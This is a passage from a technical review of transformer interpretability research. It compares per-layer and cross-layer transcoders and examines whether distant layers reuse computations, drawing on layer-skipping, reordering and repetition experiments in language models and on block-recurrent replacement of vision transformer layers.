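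Ameisen and colleagues describe this path as the amplification of a repeated computation. It is a good candidate for functional reuse, since several MLPs may recognise Copenhagen and strengthen its representation. But they point out that merging features across layers can misrepresent the model. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen features activate a feature for Denmark, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other in later layers. The cross-layer version leaves this interaction out, so it shows the wrong causes if the interaction occurs in the model itself.

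Neither per-layer nor cross-layer transcoders explain induction heads, because both methods take the model's attention patterns as given. They can trace the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but they can't explain why a head attended there. The comparison between them is therefore mainly about repetition in MLPs.

### One computation spread over several MLPs

Several MLPs may compute a single feature together, which is called cross-layer superposition. When they do, it makes sense to merge features across layers. Lindsey and colleagues think cross-layer superposition would be natural in models with more layers than a computation has steps, because neighbouring layers could then work almost in parallel.

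The "universal AND" construction shows how this could work. Suppose an MLP receives 1,000 yes-or-no features, of which only a few are on at a time, and has to compute the AND of every pair. There are 499,500 pairs, but about 1,000 neurons can be enough, because each neuron contributes to many ANDs and several neurons together represent each AND.

Now distribute these neurons at random over the MLPs of a deep network. Reserve one part of the residual stream for the inputs and another, at right angles to it, for the outputs. No neuron writes to the part that the others read, so each receives the same input as before. The stream then adds up their outputs just as the single MLP did:

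m₀(x) + m₁(x) + … + mₗ(x) = m(x)

Here x is the original input, l is the last layer and m is the original MLP. Halfway through the network, about half of the neurons have contributed, so a dictionary trained on the residual stream there would probably find half-computed features.

In this network, distant layers contribute to the same features independently. Preventing a later MLP from reading an earlier one's output changes nothing, so Kim and Lim's measure of dependence, δ, is zero for every pair of layers. The layers also do not repeat each other's work, because each contributes different neurons to the sum. A tool that merged their contributions into a single set of features would describe the network correctly.

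### When merging hides a step

Cross-layer transcoders can also merge steps that depend on one another. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the general problem to sorting, where a replacement that gives the right result may still use a different algorithm. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates a specific case in a small network whose true circuit is known.

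The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and has to determine whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The MLP at layer 0 has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if a and b match, e and f are both 0. The same holds for c and d with g and h. The MLP at layer 1 then uses only e, f, g and h to compute ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

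A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both MLPs perfectly with no active features at layer 1. It used eight features at layer 0 as a lookup table. Four detected the four inputs for which the answer is yes and wrote that answer directly into the predicted output of layer 1. The other four detected cases in which one of the pairs matched. The transcoder therefore replaced a two-step circuit with a sum of single steps. Per-layer transcoders kept both steps, because the layer 1 transcoder had to compute its output from the intermediate results.

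The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' design, a feature's penalty depends on the length of all its output vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 at each of 16 layers has a combined length of √16 = 4. If 16 separate features each write one of those vectors, their lengths add up to 16. Training therefore favours a single early feature with many outputs, whether or not the model computes something new at each layer. Such a feature can look like one shared computation when the model performs a sequence of different ones.

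Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoders avoid this particular discount by adding the lengths separately, which gives 16 in both cases. Critics of cross-layer transcoders have proposed making the same change to them. It may not be enough, since one researcher who tried it on Qwen 3 found that it did little to change how active features were distributed over the layers.

The evidence from real models is preliminary. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features at layer 0 as at later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer transcoders attributed nearly all of the model's top prediction to features at layers 0 and 1. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up fairly evenly with depth.

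Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can also lead to different explanations. When Gemma 2 2B continued a well-known software licence with the word "sell", the per-layer transcoders had active features in late layers for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also responded to 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and to none of 20 control texts. Weakening them changed the prediction to "selling", so they affect the model's behaviour. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its diagram suggested that the model had simply memorised the licence.

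The cross-layer version could still be right, since the true circuits in these models are unknown. In a cross-layer diagram, a feature that persists from layer 0 to layer 10 looks the same as a shortcut past the layers in between. The verb features are the strongest evidence because they work outside the memorised text, but they come from one case.

Some researchers have replied that a replacement's internal steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy example on inputs other than +1 and −1. That test would be useful, but two methods can agree on every input and still work differently, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Matching outputs therefore can't show whether distant layers share a computation, because that depends on the steps themselves.

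### When two circuits are the same

Studies of circuits also use "reuse" to mean that a model relies on the same components for different inputs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this for six tasks in five models. For each input, they selected the 10% of components with the greatest estimated effect on the answer. The components selected for at least half of the inputs formed the task's circuit. If Cᵢ is the selection for input i and S is the task's circuit, reuse is the average of

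|S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

or the share of each selection that belongs to the common circuit. When the components were attention heads and whole MLPs, the median was 88.6%. For individual neurons it was 3.9%. Random selections would give almost zero in both cases, because hardly any component would be selected for half of the inputs.

The high figure partly reflects how large the components are. An MLP counts as the same component even if it does something different for each input. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were whole MLPs. Removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Overlap also depends heavily on the method. Two methods for estimating a component's effect produced circuits for the same task that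 overlapped less than the circuits one method produced for different tasks.

Reuse across inputs and reuse across layers are separate properties. Suppose a model always uses a head at layer 3, another at layer 9 and an MLP at layer 14, all doing unrelated things. Its reuse across inputs is 100%, although no layer repeats another's work. Another model might have five identical lookups at different depths and use each for a fifth of the inputs. None would be selected for half of the inputs, so the lookups would add nothing to the measured reuse despite being identical. Li and Subramani's 88.6% and the 3.9% are therefore no evidence about whether distant layers have the same function.

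Two circuits can also consist of different connections and still do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this using the kind of copying task that induction heads perform. They varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with an algorithm that removes unimportant connections. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found with only one group of tokens generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups' circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

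These tests can detect real differences. The researchers also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. In the six models where ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests found differences in both structure and function. For the copying task, the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points. They also did not examine individual features inside a component.

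Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, even those the algorithm had removed. In this study, keeping the removed connections made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than they were with only the selected connections.

Bayat Makou and colleagues think the algorithm selects one of several sufficient sets of connections, partly because models contain redundant routes. Duplicate induction heads at different depths would create such a choice, since a circuit might need only one of them, but so would two routes that find the right token by different operations. Comparing whole circuits' performance can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't compare the heads themselves on the same input.

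## Skipping, swapping and repeating layers in trained models

If two distant layers do the same thing, one should be able to replace the other. To test this, researchers have removed layers from trained models, reordered them, run them in parallel and run them twice, without changing any weights. A model whose layers shared a format and an operation should keep working after all of these changes, but a model could also keep working after most of them for other reasons.

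### What each change tests

Suppose layer f normally runs just before layer g. The stream enters as h, and f(h) is what f adds to it.

| Change | Stream after the two layers |
|---|---|
| None | h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)) |
| Skip f | h + g(h) |
| Run f and g in parallel | h + f(h) + g(h) |
| Swap f and g | h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)) |
| Replace g with a copy of f | h + f(h) + f(h + f(h)) |

Running the layers in parallel removes only g(h + f(h)) − g(h), the part of g's output that depends on f's output, which is Kim and Lim's δ. Swapping the layers removes that part and adds the corresponding part for f. Both changes are harmless if neither layer's output depends much on the other's, whatever the two layers compute. Only using f in place of g requires f to compute what g computes.

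Most of these changes affect the result only slightly if each layer's update is small compared with the residual stream. Suppose two layers each add an update a tenth as long as the stream, the updates are at right angles, and changing a layer's input by 10% changes its update by 10%. Running the layers in parallel then changes the result by about 1% of the stream's length, and swapping them changes it by at most 2%. Skipping one changes it by about 10%, and replacing one with a copy of the other by about 14%. Swapping layers could therefore do very little harm to a model even if the layers had no operation in common.

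Running a block of layers twice is a different kind of test. The block has to accept its own output as input, so the two must have a similar format. If the model improves, the second pass was useful, but that doesn't show that any other layer already does the same work.

### Deleting and reordering layers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applied the deletion test, previously used on image networks, to transformers. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity.

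Lad and colleagues deleted each layer and swapped each adjacent pair in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. Except at the ends of the network, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions, and those with more layers were more robust. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, and swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia.

In the middle layers, swapping layers did less harm than deleting them. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. That may be true, but small updates approximately commute no matter what they compute, so the result is weak evidence that layers share operations. The swaps also involved only adjacent layers, not distant ones.

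In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) changed progressively longer stretches of layers centred on the middle of the model, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B and the 24-layer BERT-Large. They tested Llama 2 on science exam questions (ARC), everyday knowledge (HellaSwag), pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande), word prediction (LAMBADA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

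Performance declined gradually in most of these tests. Running the middle layers in random order did less damage than running them in reverse, and both did less damage than skipping them. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, while Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. As Sun and colleagues skipped a larger share of the layers, the performance of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters declined at similar rates.

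The reversed-order result is the most relevant to distant layers. If layers 8 to 24 run in reverse, layer 8 receives a stream that has already passed through the 16 layers that normally follow it. Running the layers in reverse worked better than removing them, so they must still have contributed something useful. This is good evidence that distant layers can use each other's streams, at least in part, though they may perform different computations on them.

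In the parallel version, every layer in the stretch received the same stream, and the model continued with the average of their outputs. This did better than skipping but worse than reversing. Feeding the average back through the same layers three times improved performance considerably, and the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of layers in the stretch.

Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have prepared their input, as a painter might add wheels only once there is a car. Averaging explains more simply why the number of passes is proportional to the number of layers averaged. Averaging ten layers' outputs moves the residual stream only a tenth as far as adding all ten updates would, so it takes about ten passes to make up the difference.

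Lad and colleagues based their four stages partly on where the damage occurred and partly on other measurements. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest in the early layers, where the model assembles words and names. In the next stage, the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction. Around the midpoint, "prediction neurons", which raise the probability of particular tokens, start to become common. They are most common at about 85% of the model's depth. In the last few layers, they are outnumbered by "suppression neurons", which lower probabilities.

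The third stage is the most interesting for reuse, because Lad and colleagues think many components there contribute to the same prediction. They trained classifiers to predict from such neurons whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than any that used one. The neurons evidently share a task, but if they all carried the same information, a group could not do better than its best member. So they seem more likely to be making different contributions to the prediction than repeating the same one.

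### Why mathematics suffered most

In most of Sun and colleagues' tests, mathematics scores were among the first to fall. When the middle layers ran in parallel, scores fell more sharply on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, than on the other benchmarks, where they declined gradually. They think step-by-step reasoning depends more on the order of layers than do tasks that mostly require knowing what words mean.

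One of their examples suggests that the problem was the arithmetic itself. Asked for the total cost of three sets of clothes, the altered Llama 2 set up every calculation correctly but wrote that three times $16.50 is $50.50 and three times $42 is $142.

GSM8K scores are also more sensitive to small errors. HellaSwag and WinoGrande only require the model to prefer the right option, while a GSM8K solution can run to dozens of tokens, and one wrong digit can spoil it. If the damage leaves each token with a 98% chance of being right, a 50-token solution has only a 36% chance of being entirely right. This can't be the whole explanation, because ARC is multiple choice and its scores also fell steeply. Some layers probably depend on the results of earlier layers within a single pass, in which case those layers are not interchangeable.

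### Shallow and deep models compared

Csordás and colleagues focused on mathematics for this reason, working mostly with ten GSM8K problems and Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, although the two affected the model's output about equally.

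A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones. For nearly all layers in the second half of the model, there was hardly any effect. The upper layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction for the current token without producing intermediate results that later tokens use. At about the same depth, updates become smaller relative to the residual stream and start to strengthen what is already there, whereas many earlier layers partly erase it. The logit lens predictions also begin to converge on the final prediction.

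Layers in the second half therefore work largely independently of one another, which helps explain why models still function when layers run in parallel. Independent layers could all apply the same operation or each apply a different one.

If a model solved a longer problem by using later copies of the same operation, harder problems should shift its work to later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect eₗ on later tokens:

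d = Σₗ l eₗ / Σₗ eₗ

The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in questions that chain several facts. This is evidence against a chain of copied lookups, but the experiment used only 20 examples at each level. The score would also miss a late lookup whose result affected only the next token.

Small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics used later layers for later steps of a calculation, so the architecture does not prevent models from using depth in this way. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly failed to produce the same pattern.

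To compare shallow and deep models, Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map for each pair of layers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 14B, predicting the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The predictions were best when both layers were at the same fraction of total depth, so the researchers describe the larger model as a "stretched out" version of the smaller one.

This agrees with Wolfram and Schein's comparison of nearest neighbours. It also has the same weakness, since the larger model could do extra work that barely affects the overall match. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the study to Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning, and again found that they underused their depth.

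### Running a block twice

If extra depth mostly adds small refinements, running some layers again might improve a model without further training. Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, tried this on Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers. Ng left the weights unchanged, whereas depth-grown models are trained further after their layers are copied. He repeated each possible block of consecutive layers, 3,240 in all, and tested the resulting models on two small sets of questions. One set had 16 hard calculations, such as the cube root of an 11-digit number, which the model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The other asked how strongly people in a described situation would feel various emotions.

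The best result came from running layers 45 to 51 twice. Ng applied this to a fine-tuned version of the model and submitted it to a public leaderboard, where it took first place. Five of the six benchmarks improved, with multistep reasoning (MuSR) up 17.7% and hard mathematics up 8.2%. These percentages are relative, since absolute gains of that size would not fit the reported average. In percentage points, the gains are about 3.6 and 2.9, and the average rose by about 1.1. Ng had not used any of these benchmarks to choose the block, so this is some of the best evidence that running a block twice can help a large model.

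Repeating a single layer nearly always made Qwen2-72B worse, which would be surprising if its middle layers were interchangeable copies of one refinement step. Ng compares the layers to the steps of a recipe, where repeating the whole recipe can help but repeating one step does not. In another model, GLM-4.7, repeating a block that started at layer 35 improved the mathematics score only if the block ended between about layers 43 and 46.

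Ng's second post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, complicates this account. He searched layer arrangements of the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B and measured 397 of the most promising again on 120 calculations and 139 emotional scenarios. Repeating layers 26 to 33 raised the emotional score by 0.101, while repeating layer 33 alone raised it by 0.095, or 94% as much.

The same result shows that small tests can be unreliable. An earlier sweep on 16 emotional scenarios had repeated every layer, including layer 33, between two and eight times, and the largest gain was only 0.013. Arrangements that combined several blocks could score higher on the small tests, but on the larger ones none offered a better balance of performance and added layers than a single contiguous block.

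Ng thinks repeating layers works where the residual stream no longer depends on the input's language or format. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, a sentence's representation was more similar to that of its Chinese translation than to that of an unrelated sentence in its own language. He compared only four sentences, but the explanation is plausible, since a block can process its own output only if that output resembles its usual input. Back-patching, covered in the section on repeated lookups, relies on a similar compatibility.

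### Half-strength repeats

Repeating layers without modification did not help every model. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* ran each possible block of Gemma 2 2B three times and tested the model on WinoGrande. Every version did worse than the original, and some did little better than guessing.

The researchers suspected that repetition pushed the stream outside the range that later layers normally receive. Their remedy was to blend the repeated result with the original. Suppose h is the stream after the block's normal run and a second run adds u. The simplest blend is then

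½h + ½(h + u) = h + ½u

so the second pass has half its usual effect. The best block for Gemma 2 2B was in the middle of the model, around layers 10 to 13.

With this blend, the model's WinoGrande accuracy rose from 68.75% to 69.53%. The researchers had used that benchmark to choose the block, so results on other tasks are better evidence. GSM8K accuracy rose from 25.0% to 26.0%, each with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, while the score on easy science questions fell slightly. Gains for Gemma 2 9B were mostly even smaller, and Llama 3 8B had mixed results. Looping usually did better than adding random noise of the same size as the change it made, so the repeated layers may have contributed something useful. But most of the gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

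### The dispute over model size

*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) tries to predict which blocks are worth repeating from how strongly each layer changes the stream. It reports that useful blocks are three to five layers long and that moving a block by one layer removes the benefit. The table shows the net number of correct answers gained or lost on 250 reasoning and mathematics questions.

| Model | Parameters | Original score | With repeated block | Net change in questions |
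|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral Instruct | 7.2B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

Panuganti concludes that repetition helps models with up to 3 billion parameters and harms those with 7 billion or more. Ng had found nearly the opposite. In smaller models he could improve one ability while worsening another, but found no block that helped across tasks, and his clearest successes were with models of 27 and 72 billion parameters. *RYS on small language models* also reports gains for larger models, with reasoning scores up by 23.5% in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Qwen3-32B. Gemma 2 2B got worse with every unmodified repeat, though it is well within the range Panuganti expects to benefit.

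The evidence for a size limit is weak. Above 3 billion parameters, it comes from two models, one of which answered only four fewer questions correctly. The original scores are also odd because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scores higher than the versions with two and five times as many parameters. Panuganti counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected text, so some of the differences may reflect how the models phrased their answers.

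Mistral's results show that the choice of test can matter more than size. Repeating a three-layer block starting at layer 2 raised the model's score on a small reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%, the largest gain in the paper. Panuganti also repeated an early block on the 250 questions, and there the model's score fell by 5.6 points.

The percentages from the small test are all close to multiples of one seventeenth, so the test probably had 17 questions. Mistral's gain would then be seven questions, Qwen3-8B's four and Qwen3-32B's three.

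This also weakens the claim about exact boundaries. Panuganti notes that a block starting at layer 3 preserved a perfect reasoning score in a Qwen model, while one starting at layer 8 reduced it to 94.1%, or one wrong answer out of 17. His own sweeps also moved the blocks five layers at a time, so they could not have located boundaries to the exact layer. Ng's scans moved the boundaries one layer at a time, but used very few questions.

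### The best of many blocks

Choosing the highest score from many candidates exaggerates how much the best one helps. Suppose 117 blocks, the number tried for Qwen3-8B, all leave a model with a true accuracy of 50%, and their scores on 17 questions vary independently. The best block would still score about 80% on average, an apparent gain of 30 points. In practice, the modified models get many of the same questions right, so the exaggeration should be smaller, but a gain of 23.5 points for the best block is still weak evidence on its own. *One Layer, +12%*, by Austin's Nerdy Things, has the same problem with 667 configurations.

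Researchers can avoid this selection bias by testing only their final choice on a new set of questions. Ng's leaderboard result meets that standard. His later comparison of 397 arrangements is less exposed to the bias than the original search because it used more questions, but he still picked the winners using the scores he reported.

The location of the useful blocks is also uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, Panuganti's method predicts useful blocks at layers 8 to 10 and in the last three layers. *RYS on small language models* selected three layers starting at layer 16. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tested contiguous blocks on part of the MMLU-Pro knowledge benchmark and got the best result from repeating layers 18 to 22.

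The last two results at least agree that the most promising layers to repeat are in the middle of the model, as do Ng's posts and the Gemma experiments. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found gains from repeating the first layers instead, but they duplicated only the attention sublayers.

Westerhoff and colleagues also found two boundaries in Qwen3-8B, at layers 6 and 25. Accuracy collapsed when they repeated or skipped a block with layers from both sides of layer 6, while skipping layers past layer 25 did little harm. The same boundaries appeared when they compared the output distributions associated with each layer. This supports the idea that a block can be repeated or removed more safely if its input and output share a format. They acknowledge that the result comes from one model and one benchmark.

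Most of Westerhoff and colleagues' study tests a more flexible approach, used in a system called Polar, which gives each question its own "program" that skips some blocks of up to four layers and repeats others. They searched for programs that made six models answer correctly, and confirmed that combining skips and repeats solved more questions than either alone and that harder questions needed more repetition.

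This kind of search can succeed by luck because it checks each program against the right answer. If 20 programs guess at random on a question with ten options, at least one will be right 88% of the time. Real programs do better than random guessing, but several of the study's findings suggest that luck plays a part. When a program had corrected a wrong answer, undoing a single edit usually made it fail. On MMLU-Pro, the programs also adapted to the position of the right answer rather than its content.

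A practical system has to choose the program without knowing the answer. Polar's developers had reported that a small network could do this. When Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment in the original setup, the network improved results only by fixing the format of the answers, and using one fixed program for every question worked better. With a prompt that already ensured the right format, the network's first choice was always the ordinary order of layers. Some fixed programs still solved questions that the ordinary order did not, so repetition can change what a model gets right, but there is little evidence yet that particular questions need particular layers repeated.

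### Interchangeable layers or small updates

Models might tolerate so many of these changes because their middle layers are near-copies, so that when one is removed, others still perform much the same computation. Or each layer might make a small, distinct contribution that the rest of the model can function without.

Studies of self-repair show that models can compensate for a disabled component without having a spare copy of it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete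 and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms that can help compensate for a missing head without a second component repeating what it did. The first is the normalisation just before the output, which divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose the stream consists of a part of length 4 and a head's contribution of length 3, at right angles. The total length is 5, so normalisation scales the first part to 0.8. Without the head, the total length is 4 and the first part is scaled to 1. This 25% increase in the remaining part offsets some of the loss.

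In the second mechanism, called anti-erasure, a small number of neurons stop cancelling part of a head's output when the head is removed. If a head adds 10 units of support for a word and later neurons normally cancel 3, the net support is 7. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the model loses 7 units instead of 10. *The Hydra Effect* describes late MLPs that push down the model's leading prediction, and these MLPs could work in a similar way.

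Some compensation may still come from true backups. Rushing and Nanda also suggest, more speculatively, that self-repair results from iterative inference, in which every layer reduces the remaining error. If each of 20 layers removes a fifth of the error it receives, about 1.2% of the original error is left at the end, or about 1.4% if one layer is skipped. Such layers could partly replace one another even if they used different operations.

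The best way to distinguish between the two explanations is to replace layers with copies of another layer. Sun and colleagues replaced each of the middle layers with a copy of the model's central layer. If the layers were interchangeable, this should have worked much better than skipping them. Instead, the replacement did worse than every other change they tried, and performance quickly fell to the level of guessing.

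Layers with small, distinct updates would produce this result. Suppose nine layers normally add updates of equal length at right angles to one another. Skipping all nine leaves the final stream three update lengths from its usual value. Replacing them with nine copies of the central layer, each adding that layer's usual update, leaves the stream about 8.5 update lengths away. Sun and colleagues' measurements fit this account, since the copies made the states drift apart and the variance rose sharply in the last two layers.

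So the middle layers of Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large are not simply copies of their central layer, and the small-update explanation is more convincing for these models. The experiment doesn't rule out more limited reuse. It compared every layer only with the central one, so it could have missed a close match between two others, such as layers 10 and 20. It also didn't translate between the layers' coordinates, and it replaced whole layers even though only one head or a few neurons might have a counterpart elsewhere.

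## Replacing many layers with a few repeated ones

Copying one trained layer over its neighbours made Llama 2 perform no better than guessing, but training a new layer to replace several others might work better. Most research on this question concerns vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra "class" token gathers information about the whole image, and a classifier can take its final state as input.

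### The block-recurrent hypothesis

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) found runs of layers with similar states in many vision transformers. Similar states don't show that the layers perform the same operation, so they proposed a stronger, testable claim that a few layers, each applied several times in a row, could reproduce the whole computation.

Let hₗ be the states of all tokens after layer l of the original network, which has L layers. Let ĥₗ be the states after l steps of a replacement with only k different layers, where k is much smaller than L. The hypothesis is that, averaged over natural images,

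E‖hₗ − ĥₗ‖ ≤ ε for every l from 1 to L

In a 12-layer network, one shared layer A might replace layers 1 to 7 and another, B, layers 8 to 12. Then

ĥₗ = Aˡ(h₀) for l ≤ 7, and ĥₗ = Bˡ⁻⁷(A⁷(h₀)) for l > 7

where Aˡ means l applications of A. The replacement has fewer weights but runs as many steps as the original, so it is no faster. The hypothesis doesn't fix ε or say how small k must be, which makes it a matter of degree.

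Matching the states at every depth is harder than matching the output. In the usual form of distillation, a smaller network learns to reproduce only a larger one's final output, and it can compute that output in any way, such as by making most of the changes in its last few steps. Under the hypothesis, step 5 has to turn roughly the state that the original layer 5 received into roughly the state that it produced. But the extra targets add less difficulty than one might expect, because neighbouring states are so alike. If two consecutive states have a cosine of 0.98, a step that changes nothing already has a cosine of about 0.98 with its target.

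### Training the replacement

Jacobs and colleagues' method, Raptor, starts by choosing which layers to group. It calculates the average cosine Sᵢⱼ between a token's states at layers i and j, then cuts the stack into k phases, or runs of consecutive layers. For a phase of n layers, the score is the average similarity within it,

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ

and the method picks the cuts that give the highest total score. Jacobs and colleagues treat this as a version of the max-cut problem from graph theory. Their main experiments used DINOv2 ViT-B, a 12-layer image model from Meta, and 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. With two phases, the cut fell after layer 7. Three phases covered layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12, and a fourth split the first of these after layer 4.

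Each phase gets one new layer with the same design as the originals. In teacher forcing, this shared layer receives the original network's true state hₗ and learns to predict hₗ₊₁. That keeps errors from building up during training, but in use the layer will receive its own earlier output instead of the true state. Training therefore combines two errors,

λ d(A(hₗ), hₗ₊₁) + (1 − λ) d(A(ĥₗ), hₗ₊₁)

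where d measures the distance between states. The weight λ falls from 0.5 to 0 over the first five of 20 passes through the data, so the layer soon learns only from its own predictions. Once each shared layer has learned its phase separately, a second stage connects them and trains the whole sequence.

The shared layer also receives the number of the original layer it is imitating. A small network turns this number into scaling factors for the attention output, the MLP output and the resulting state.

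### How well it works

To evaluate Raptor, Jacobs and colleagues froze it and trained simple classifiers on its final states. The table gives results for classifying ImageNet photographs, labelling every part of a scene (ADE20k, scored by overlap with the true regions) and estimating how far away each point is (NYUv2, scored by error). ViT-S is a smaller DINOv2 model with states half as wide.

| Model | Different layers | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k overlap | NYUv2 error |
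|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor | 2 | 81.2% | 39.6% | 0.648 |
| Raptor | 3 | 83.0% | 43.0% | 0.618 |
| Raptor | 4 | 83.2% | 43.6% | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 12 | 80.9% | 44.6% | 0.600 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 12 | 84.5% | 47.5% | 0.578 |

Two shared layers retain 96% of ViT-B's ImageNet accuracy and three retain 98%. These results are less impressive given that ViT-S also reaches 96%. On the other two tasks, even four shared layers did worse than ViT-S. Those tasks depend on the state of every patch, while classification can succeed if the class token is right.

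The size of the gap in distance estimation is uncertain. Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026) retested the same Raptor models in *One Block, Multiple Depths*. They found that three shared layers matched ViT-B's error of 0.567 with a linear readout but had a slightly higher error with a nonlinear one, at 0.506 against 0.486. *LoopDVR* (2026), a system for tasks that label every part of an image, shares layers less extensively. It divides 12 layers into six groups by similarity and leaves the last layer on its own.

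With three shared layers, teacher forcing alone gave only 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Training on the model's own predictions raised this to 72.7%, and adding the layer number raised it to 75.2%. Weighting the class token more heavily brought it to 76.7%, the joint second stage to 82.4%, and fine-tuning the classifier to 83.0%.

The 3.9% figure is informative because the original layers can tolerate small errors. When Jacobs and colleagues slightly disturbed a state in a larger DINOv2 model, the state moved back towards its usual path, on average, as it passed through later layers. The teacher-forced layers evidently lacked this robustness, so at best they had learned the originals' behaviour only on the exact states used in training.

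The final match is also fairly loose at some depths. The cosine similarity between Raptor's states and DINOv2's was mostly above 0.7. At 0.7, the two vectors are about 45 degrees apart, so even with the best rescaling, Raptor's state would account for only about half of the squared length of DINOv2's.

### Exchanging the original layers

Jacobs and colleagues tested functional reuse more directly by using the original weights. They replaced one, two or three layers of DINOv2 ViT-B with another layer from the same model. Accuracy held up when the replacement came from the same phase as the layers it replaced, but collapsed when it came from a different phase.

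This result is better evidence than Raptor itself that layers within a phase do similar things, because the replacement layer was not trained for its new position. It also differs from Sun and colleagues' result in language models, although they replaced the whole middle of the network with one layer. But Jacobs and colleagues compared the replacements only with one another, not with deleting the layer. Transformers often work nearly as well with a single layer missing, so a harmless replacement suggests a shared function only if it does better than deletion.

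Distance could also explain part of the contrast. Two layers in the same phase are usually closer together than two in different phases, and nearby layers receive more similar inputs. A fairer comparison would hold distance constant, for example by comparing the effect of swapping same-phase layers 6 and 7 with that of swapping layers 7 and 8, which are in different phases.

Another possible explanation is the size of the updates. *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (Tomar, Aasan and colleagues, 2026) measured the patch states in DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. In late layers, the update vector was longer than the state vector it was added to. If such a layer were moved to an early position, its update could outweigh the existing state, even if its operation were otherwise suitable. Rescaling the moved layer's input and output could correct for this.

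### The same states from different functions

Even a perfect Raptor model would not show that the original layers share a function. Suppose the input to a two-layer network is always a number between 0 and 1. The first layer adds 10, and the second doubles what it receives, so 0.3 becomes 10.3 and then 20.6. A single function that adds 10 to numbers below 5 and doubles all others reproduces both states exactly when applied twice. The block-recurrent hypothesis therefore holds with ε = 0 and one shared layer, even though one original layer adds and the other multiplies.

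One shared layer can replace two because the two never receive the same input. The state can indicate how far the computation has progressed, so the shared layer's computation can vary accordingly. Raptor's shared layers also receive the layer number, so they don't have to rely on the state for this information. The layer number contributed only 2.5 points in the ablation, but the researchers added it before the second stage of training, so its value in the finished model is unclear.

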